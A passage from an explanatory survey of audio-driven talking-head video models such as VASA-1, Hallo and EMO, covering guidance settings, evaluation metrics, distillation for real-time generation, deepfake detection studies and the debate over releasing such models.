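$H$ is the transformer, $X^t$ is the noisy movement, $C$ is the full set of conditions, and $C|_{c=\emptyset}$ is the same set without condition $c$. The formula gives the ordinary prediction when $\lambda_c=0$ and adds half of the change that the condition makes when $\lambda_c=0.5$. Each guided condition requires another run of the network at every step, which takes little compute for a small transformer but a lot for a model that denoises whole frames.

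VASA-1 and Hallo both vary the strength of the audio guidance, but they use different scales. In VASA-1, a setting of 0 turns guidance off. Hallo's lowest setting is 1, which by the usual convention means no guidance.

| Audio guidance | SyncNet confidence | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| VASA-1: 0 | 7.134 | 116.5 |
| VASA-1: 0.5 (default) | 7.957 | 105.9 |
| VASA-1: 1.0 | 8.218 | 104.9 |
| VASA-1: 2.0 | 8.295 | 104.3 |
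| Hallo: 1.0 | 5.742 | 194.3 |
| Hallo: 3.5 (default) | 7.658 | 195.2 |
| Hallo: 6.0 | 7.952 | 229.1 |

In Hallo, moderate guidance improved lip sync with almost no drawback, but the strongest setting made both FVD and FID worse. In VASA-1, FVD kept improving slightly as guidance increased, but the videos did not improve. At high settings, Xu and colleagues saw exaggerated mouth movements on loud sounds and a jittering head during fast speech. The head-motion measure rose from 0.316 to 0.395, close to the value for real video, but some of that increase was presumably jitter. They chose a guidance setting of 0.5, although stronger guidance scored better on three of their measures.

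Cutting the denoising steps from 50 to 10 also raised the sync score (SyncNet confidence) from 7.957 to 8.293, but head motion fell from 0.316 to 0.243 and FVD worsened to 117.1.

### What SyncNet scores miss

On VoxCeleb2, VASA-1 had a SyncNet confidence of 8.841, compared with 7.640 for the real videos. The cause seems to differ from Wav2Lip's, because VASA-1's score on the one-minute clips fell just below that of real video when Xu and colleagues turned audio guidance off. Guidance seems to make the mouth follow the sound more clearly than real speakers' mouths do, so a score above that of real video does not mean the result is more realistic.

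A broader problem is that many other measures compare each generated frame with the real frame at the same moment. A nod that comes a fifth of a second late counts as an error, though no viewer would mind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporally-Aligned Evaluation for Audio-Driven Talking Head Generation*, propose to align the two videos in time before comparing them. They convert the videos into sequences of features $F$ and $G$ and compute

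$$-\gamma\log\sum_{\pi}\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{(t,s)\in\pi}d(F_t,G_s)\Big)$$

Each $\pi$ is an alignment that matches the frames of one video to those of the other without changing their order, and $d$ is the distance between two matched frames. Alignments with a small total distance dominate the sum, and as $\gamma$ approaches 0, only the one with the smallest total distance counts. Dividing by the length of the longer video gives the score. The features can describe image content, identity, lip sync, head pose or expression.

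Zhang and colleagues applied this to 20 public systems on seven datasets, but not to EMO or VASA-1. Lip-focused methods such as Wav2Lip had the best ordinary SyncNet scores but not the most realistic videos, and their lead in sync shrank after alignment. Methods with a separate description of movement, such as SadTalker, were the fastest and had the least jitter between neighbouring frames. But over whole clips, the group that includes Hallo came closer to the real head and face movements.

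Alignment corrects for a late nod, but if the real speaker nodded and the generated one tilted her head, the score is still poor, even when both movements suit the sentence. The one-to-many problem therefore remains. The benchmark also lacks human ratings, which Zhang and colleagues say would be useful, so it is still unclear whether the aligned scores match viewers' judgments better.

### How full-frame models became real-time

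Full-frame models could not be used live because they needed dozens of denoising steps and their frames attended to later frames in the same clip, so no frame was ready until the whole clip was. In 2025 and 2026, researchers addressed both problems by training a fast "student" model to imitate a slow "teacher". The student generates video in short chunks, uses only a few steps for each, and attends only to the past.

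Song, He and colleagues (2026), in *InteractiveAvatar*, describe a system of this type that answers a user's speech with words and actions. It builds on Wan 2.2, a video transformer with 5 billion parameters, and training has four stages:

1. The model learns to generate video from a picture and audio. Frames can still attend to later ones.
2. A separate module learns to compress earlier frames into a compact memory, from which the model can reconstruct them.
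3. The model switches to seeing only the past. It learns to follow the path by which the first model turns a given sample of noise into a video.
4. Distillation reduces the number of steps. The student generates long videos from its own earlier output, and training brings the results closer to the teacher's.

In the last stage, the student is trained on its own imperfect frames, the same kind of input it will have in use. This addresses the mismatch that ruined long videos in Diffused Heads. The training uses distribution matching distillation (DMD), which compares the student's overall distribution of videos with the teacher's, so the student doesn't have to copy particular videos. One network estimates how to change a noisy video to make it more typical of the teacher, another does the same for the student, and the difference between the two estimates gives the direction of the student's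 update. The second network has to keep learning as the student changes, so training alternates between it and the student, somewhat as in a GAN.

Distillation raised the speed from 1.27 to 26.68 frames per second on H100 GPUs. In the same comparison, Hallo3 reached 0.28 and Wan-S2V 0.26. Image quality was mid-range among the systems compared, with an FVD of 701.4 against 632.6 for the best system, which generated only 0.09 frames per second. The first frame appears about 2.6 seconds after the user speaks. The language model that prepares the spoken reply takes about 1.6 seconds of this, and generating and decoding the video takes half a second. Because the memory has limits, quality can decline and generated objects may gradually disappear in long videos or after large movements.

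Lips often start to form a sound before it is audible, so a student model that receives only past input has trouble animating them. EMO could read two frames ahead in the recording. *Hallo-Live* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates both speech and video from a text prompt, so no future audio exists yet. The model drafts the next block of audio, lets the current video frames attend to it, then discards the draft and generates the block again. It runs at 20.38 frames per second with a delay of 0.94 seconds on two H200 GPUs. The team's ratios imply that its teacher model runs at about 1.3 frames per second with a delay of over 90 seconds.

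During distillation, Li and colleagues also give more weight to samples that score well on image quality, natural speech and lip sync. The lip-sync reward is based on SyncNet, so Hallo-Live, like Wav2Lip, is trained partly to satisfy SyncNet, and a good SyncNet score is weak evidence that its lip sync is good.

### The loss of variety

Distillation makes the movement less varied. In *Where and When to Force*, Su, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the teacher model OmniAvatar with LiveTalk, a student distilled from it. They gave each model the same 100 picture-audio pairs, generated four videos per pair from different random noise, and measured how much the four differed. The student's videos varied 37.9% less than the teacher's in the person excluding the mouth, 10.4% less in the mouth and 1.4% less in the background. People in the teacher's videos raised and waved their hands in different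 ways, while those in the student's videos hardly moved their hands.

The cause lies in what DMD minimises, the divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_T(x)}\right]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the student's distribution of videos and $p_T$ the teacher's. The average runs over videos that the student generates. A movement that the teacher would never make is penalised heavily, but one that the student never tries does not enter the average at all. The student can therefore do well by keeping to a few safe movements. The mouth loses less because the audio leaves it little choice.

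Su and colleagues' remedy, Routed Forcing, adds real videos to the training signal, but only at high noise levels and only for parts of the person other than the mouth. The model determines broad movement at high noise levels and draws details at low ones, where a real video with the hands in a different position would cause blur. Routed Forcing keeps ordinary DMD for the mouth and background, which protects lip sync and scene stability.

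Compared with ordinary distillation, Routed Forcing increased movement by up to 45% and variety by 7 to 25%, depending on the measure, without harming lip sync. This probably does not restore all the lost movement, because undoing a 37.9% loss would take an increase of about 61%, although the two figures come from different tests. The fastest full-frame models therefore still have a milder form of the problem that led researchers to diffusion, in which the lips are accurate but the person moves too little.

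## Deepfake detection and the release of the models

Portrait-animation systems such as EMO, Hallo and VASA-1 need only one photograph and one voice recording, and many people have put both online. The recording can be real speech taken out of context or new speech in a cloned voice. *What I See is What I Hear* (Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) lists what an impersonator has to collect for other kinds of fake. A short sample is enough to clone a voice. Putting someone's face on an actor takes one photo of the person and an existing video of the actor. SyncTalk, the lip-syncing tool tested in the paper, needs minutes of video of the person.

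The best-known video-call fraud became public in early February 2024, before the teams behind EMO, VASA-1 and Hallo had published anything about them. A finance worker transferred $25 million during a call with a fake chief financial officer. *TalkingHeadBench* (Xiong, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites the case but does not name the software involved. Incident reports seldom name the software, according to Pasternak and colleagues. They give one exception, Haotian AI, a real-time package marketed for scams, which swaps faces with an openly available model called InSwapper-128.

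### How well people detect the fakes

In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could spot deepfakes, including some made with VASA-1. They recruited 271 people online, who each rated 20 silent five-second clips on a five-point scale from "Definitely computer generated" to "Definitely taken by camera". The fakes came from ten generators, six of which had their own categories. VASA-1 shared a category with Diffused Heads, DreamTalk and SyncTalk, so the study gives no separate result for it.

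The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" rating than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing gives 50%. In the category that includes VASA-1, people reached an AUC of 91.4% but classified only 19 of the 40 fakes (47.5%) as fake. They classified all the real clips correctly. Both results can hold because the AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. Most fakes looked more suspicious than the real clips, but about half did not look suspicious enough for viewers to call them fake.

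A single viewer would probably do worse than 91.4%, because Hasan and colleagues averaged all the ratings of a clip before computing the AUC. With 5,420 ratings for 320 clips, each average combines about 17 people's ratings. In the same category, the AUC was 97.0% for high-resolution clips and 83.5% for low-resolution ones, which are closer to what people see in a poor video call.

The VASA-1 clips may also not have been typical. Hasan and colleagues write that they generated their videos with open-source models from the original developers, but Microsoft has not published VASA-1's code, and the paper does not explain how they got the VASA-1 clips. If the clips came from Microsoft's demonstrations, Microsoft presumably chose good ones.

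Silent clips don't test lip sync or the voice, and adding sound could make detection easier or harder. A viewer might notice that the lips don't match a consonant or that the voice is synthetic, but a familiar voice might also make a mediocre video convincing.

Two later studies used clips with sound, though neither included EMO, Hallo or VASA-1. Pasternak and colleagues tested 80 people in person, and the 31 with normal hearing judged 88.0% of the clips correctly. Participants overall, including deaf and hard-of-hearing people, were better at detecting face swaps (88.6%) than SyncTalk's lip-synced videos (81.5%). In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) found much lower accuracy among 110 online participants, who scored 63.3% on clips from FakeAVCeleb, a 2021 collection, and 59.5% on clips from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. When they judged the same clips again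 after learning the right answers, they reached only 68% on each set. They also overestimated their accuracy by about 12 percentage points.

Hashmi and colleagues used older fakes, so better fakes are unlikely to explain their lower figures. The setting may have mattered more. Pasternak and colleagues' participants sat with a researcher, could replay each clip and had to explain every answer, which encourages close attention.

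In all three studies, people knew that some clips were fake, whereas someone who answers a video call usually gets no warning. Pasternak and colleagues cite evidence that warnings make people more likely to call genuine videos fake without making them better at recognising fakes.

### How well software detects them

Hasan and colleagues also ran ten detectors on their clips. On the category that included VASA-1, the detectors' AUCs ranged from 47% to 71%, so several did no better than guessing. On full-length videos, the best detector, Xception, reached 83.5%. People and detectors failed on different videos. People recognised the output of AniFaceDiff, another diffusion system, almost perfectly (99.4%), but the detectors scored only 41% to 56% on it.

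Hasan and colleagues argue that diffusion fakes are inherently harder to detect than GAN fakes. The lowest error rate that any detector can reach, given equal numbers of real and fake videos, is

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{1-\text{TV}(P_r,P_f)}{2}$$

where $P_r$ and $P_f$ are the distributions of real and fake videos. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. AniFaceDiff has a lower FID and FVD than the GAN method HyperReenact, from which Hasan and colleagues conclude that its TV is lower as well. But their own inequality, $\text{TV}\le\sqrt{\text{FID}}/(2\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ describes the spread of the features, only gives an upper limit. A lower limit on how large the distance can be does not prove that the distance is smaller. The near-perfect human score also shows that AniFaceDiff's videos contain plenty of evidence that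 they are fake.

Their other explanation is more convincing. Most of the ten detectors were trained on older datasets such as FaceForensics++, from 2019, and detectors tend to learn the flaws of particular generators. Xiong and colleagues tested this directly by controlling which generators' output the detectors were trained on.

The collection contains 2,994 of the nearly 8,000 videos generated for it. Experts removed videos with visible flaws. Videos that four existing detectors all flagged with at least 90% confidence were also removed, to make the collection harder for software. The generators include Hallo, Hallo2, AniPortrait and EMOPortraits, which is unrelated to Alibaba's EMO.

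Xiong and colleagues then trained and tested seven detectors. They measured AUC and the share of fakes each detector catches when it may wrongly flag only 0.1% of real videos. A platform that checks a million real videos would still get 1,000 false alarms at that rate. The table shows five of the detectors. "Known" means the detector had trained on videos from the same generator, but not on the people in the test. "New" is the combined test, in which both the generator and the people were unfamiliar.

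| Fakes caught at 0.1% false alarms | Hallo2, known | Hallo2, new | EMOPortraits, known | EMOPortraits, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALL | 98% | 82% | 98% | 48% |
| DeepFake-Adapter | 98% | 80% | 25% | 53% |
| AltFreezing | 88% | 64% | 89% | 26% |
| LipFD | 62% | 40% | 50% | 14% |
| HiFi-Net | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

HiFi-Net's AUC on Hallo2 fell from 0.92 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, when Hallo2 was left out of its training data. TALL, which looks for inconsistencies between frames, still caught 81% of Hallo2's fakes when only the generator was new and 82% in the combined test, but it missed about half of the EMOPortraits fakes. Xiong and colleagues mapped which parts of the picture influenced TALL's decisions and found that some of its errors came from relying on the background instead of the face.

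These percentages are imprecise because each test used at most 1,600 real videos. A 0.1% limit therefore allows at most one false alarm, and a single unusual real video can change the result a lot. This may be why DeepFake-Adapter did better on EMOPortraits when the generator was new. The general decline on unfamiliar generators is clearer because it also appears at the looser 1% limit, where TALL's average fell from 99% with known generators to 87% in the combined test.

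EMOPortraits may be the best available guide to how detectable VASA-1 is. Its lead author, Nikita Drobyshev, also led the work on MegaPortraits, the source of VASA-1's renderer, and EMOPortraits has a similar design. EMOPortraits was the hardest of the six main generators to detect, though VASA-1 could still have different and more obvious flaws.

Xu and colleagues at Microsoft reported a much more reassuring 97.8% for a detector trained on VASA-1's own output. This result is comparable to those in the "known" columns, where TALL also did very well. It doesn't show how well a detector would identify VASA-1's videos without training on them, and most outside researchers can't train on them while the model is unavailable.

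Training data may also explain why studies disagree about whether people or software are better at detecting deepfakes. Hashmi and colleagues cite accuracies of 87.5% to 97.5% for software detectors on FakeAVCeleb clips, compared with 63.3% for people on the same clips. People did better than the detectors in Hasan and colleagues' study, where the fakes were newer than most of the detectors' training data.

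### Microsoft's change of course

Microsoft first presented VASA-1 as research only. On the project page, Xu and colleagues showed computer-generated faces and the Mona Lisa, but no real people. They listed possible benefits, such as helping people with communication difficulties, and acknowledged that others could use the technique for impersonation. They said they would not release a demo, an API, a product or further technical details "until we are certain that the technology will be used responsibly" and in line with proper regulations. The Stack dates this statement to 15 April 2024 and notes that Meta had withheld a speech model until synthetic speech became easier to detect.

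VASA-1 reached the public less than a year and a half later. Tech Edition's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats* (2025) reports that Microsoft launched Copilot Portraits on 29 September 2025, giving its AI assistant an animated face for voice conversations. The article quotes a post on the Copilot Discord server that names VASA-1 as the underlying technology. According to Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits*, the experiment offered 40 deliberately stylised faces to a limited group of adults in Canada, the UK and the US, with time limits and clear signs that they were talking to an AI. Users could choose only from Microsoft's faces, so they could not use Portraits to impersonate anyone.

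Photo Avatar, a service for businesses on Microsoft's Azure cloud, removed that protection. DONGLI (2025) announced its public preview on Microsoft's blog on 20 November 2025, in *Advancing Speech Innovation with Azure Speech in Microsoft Foundry*. Customers could choose one of 30 standard faces or have an avatar made from a single image they supplied. Gulf Air, for example, used the avatars as virtual assistants in staff training.

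Microsoft limits access to custom avatars, which can show real people, and gives the spread of "harmful deepfakes" as one reason. According to its preview documentation, customers had to apply for access, and the person shown in a photo had to record a video of themselves reading a consent statement, unless the face was invented. For avatars made from video recordings, Microsoft says it checks the recorded statement against a set script.

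Microsoft has since made custom avatars easier to create. Its staff used to set up each photo avatar by hand, for a small number of partners. In June, Microsoft's *Generally Available* (2026) announced that business customers could create them in an online portal, in hours instead of weeks. The announcement does not mention consent or whether customers still have to apply. They did in May, when Amrutha M (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum, in *Custom Avatar*, why an application had gone unanswered. Support staff replied that custom avatars required a review and were open only to customers who worked directly with a Microsoft account team.

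Microsoft attaches content credentials to the finished mp4 files from its avatar service. The credentials are a signed record that gives the time and names the service as the generator. They follow an open standard, C2PA, and anyone can check them with a free online tool. Microsoft's *Azure-Speech-Text-to-speech-Avatar* lists live video as another output of the service. The credentials do not cover live video, although real-time conversation is one of VASA-1's main strengths and a likely setting for fraud. Pasternak and colleagues also point out that such standards work only if the sites and programs that handle a video adopt them.

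Microsoft did not refer to its 2024 conditions when it announced either Portraits or Photo Avatar, so it is unclear whether it considered them met. New regulation is unlikely to explain the launches. The EU's AI Act includes duties to mark AI-generated video and disclose deepfakes, but these were not due to apply until August 2026, after all three launches. In the US, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 covers intimate images published without consent, not impersonation in general. Microsoft may have decided that its own access and consent rules were enough. They address the misuse that worried Xu and colleagues, but company rules are not the "proper regulations" mentioned in the 2024 statement.

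### What Fudan and Alibaba released

Fudan University, by contrast, published Hallo's code and trained weights in June 2024, two months after Microsoft's statement. Xiong and colleagues list Hallo, Hallo2 and Hallo3 under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to use, change and sell the software. People can run Hallo on their own computers, where nobody checks whose photograph they use or whether that person has agreed.

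Alibaba published a paper and demonstration videos for EMO, but not its code or weights. In April 2024 it added EMO to its Tongyi app, where users could animate a photo with ready-made audio clips but could not make the person in it say words of their choosing. The app did not help researchers who wanted to study the model.

### The arguments over release

The main argument for withholding a model is that its developer cannot take it back after publishing the weights. A company that offers the model as a service can require consent, keep records and close accounts. Pasternak and colleagues note that people who run a model themselves avoid all these controls. For example, Haotian AI, a business that served fraudsters, built its product on the openly available model InSwapper-128. Withholding also gives the developer time to train a detector on the model's output and share it before videos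 made with the model spread. TalkingHeadBench suggests that such a detector would work much better than one not trained on that output.

The main argument against withholding a model is that it achieves little when others are available. Hallo was free to download within two months of VASA-1's announcement. Unlike VASA-1, however, Hallo could not run in real time, so it suited recorded messages but not live calls. Fast models that generate whole frames followed in 2025 and 2026. Microsoft's decision to withhold VASA-1 may therefore have delayed live impersonation from a single photo, but criminals already had real-time face-swapping, so the practical benefit was probably small.

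Withholding models also makes detection research harder. Xiong and colleagues chose only generators with public code, so their benchmark includes three versions of Hallo but neither EMO nor VASA-1. Open release also carries a risk, since developers can use the same benchmarks to make their fakes harder to detect, as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge.

A developer can avoid part of this dilemma by keeping the model private and giving researchers a large set of labelled videos. Researchers could use the videos to train and compare detectors, but they could not try the model on new faces or recordings. Xu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they wanted to use VASA-1 to advance forgery detection, but TalkingHeadBench, published in 2025, contains no VASA-1 videos.
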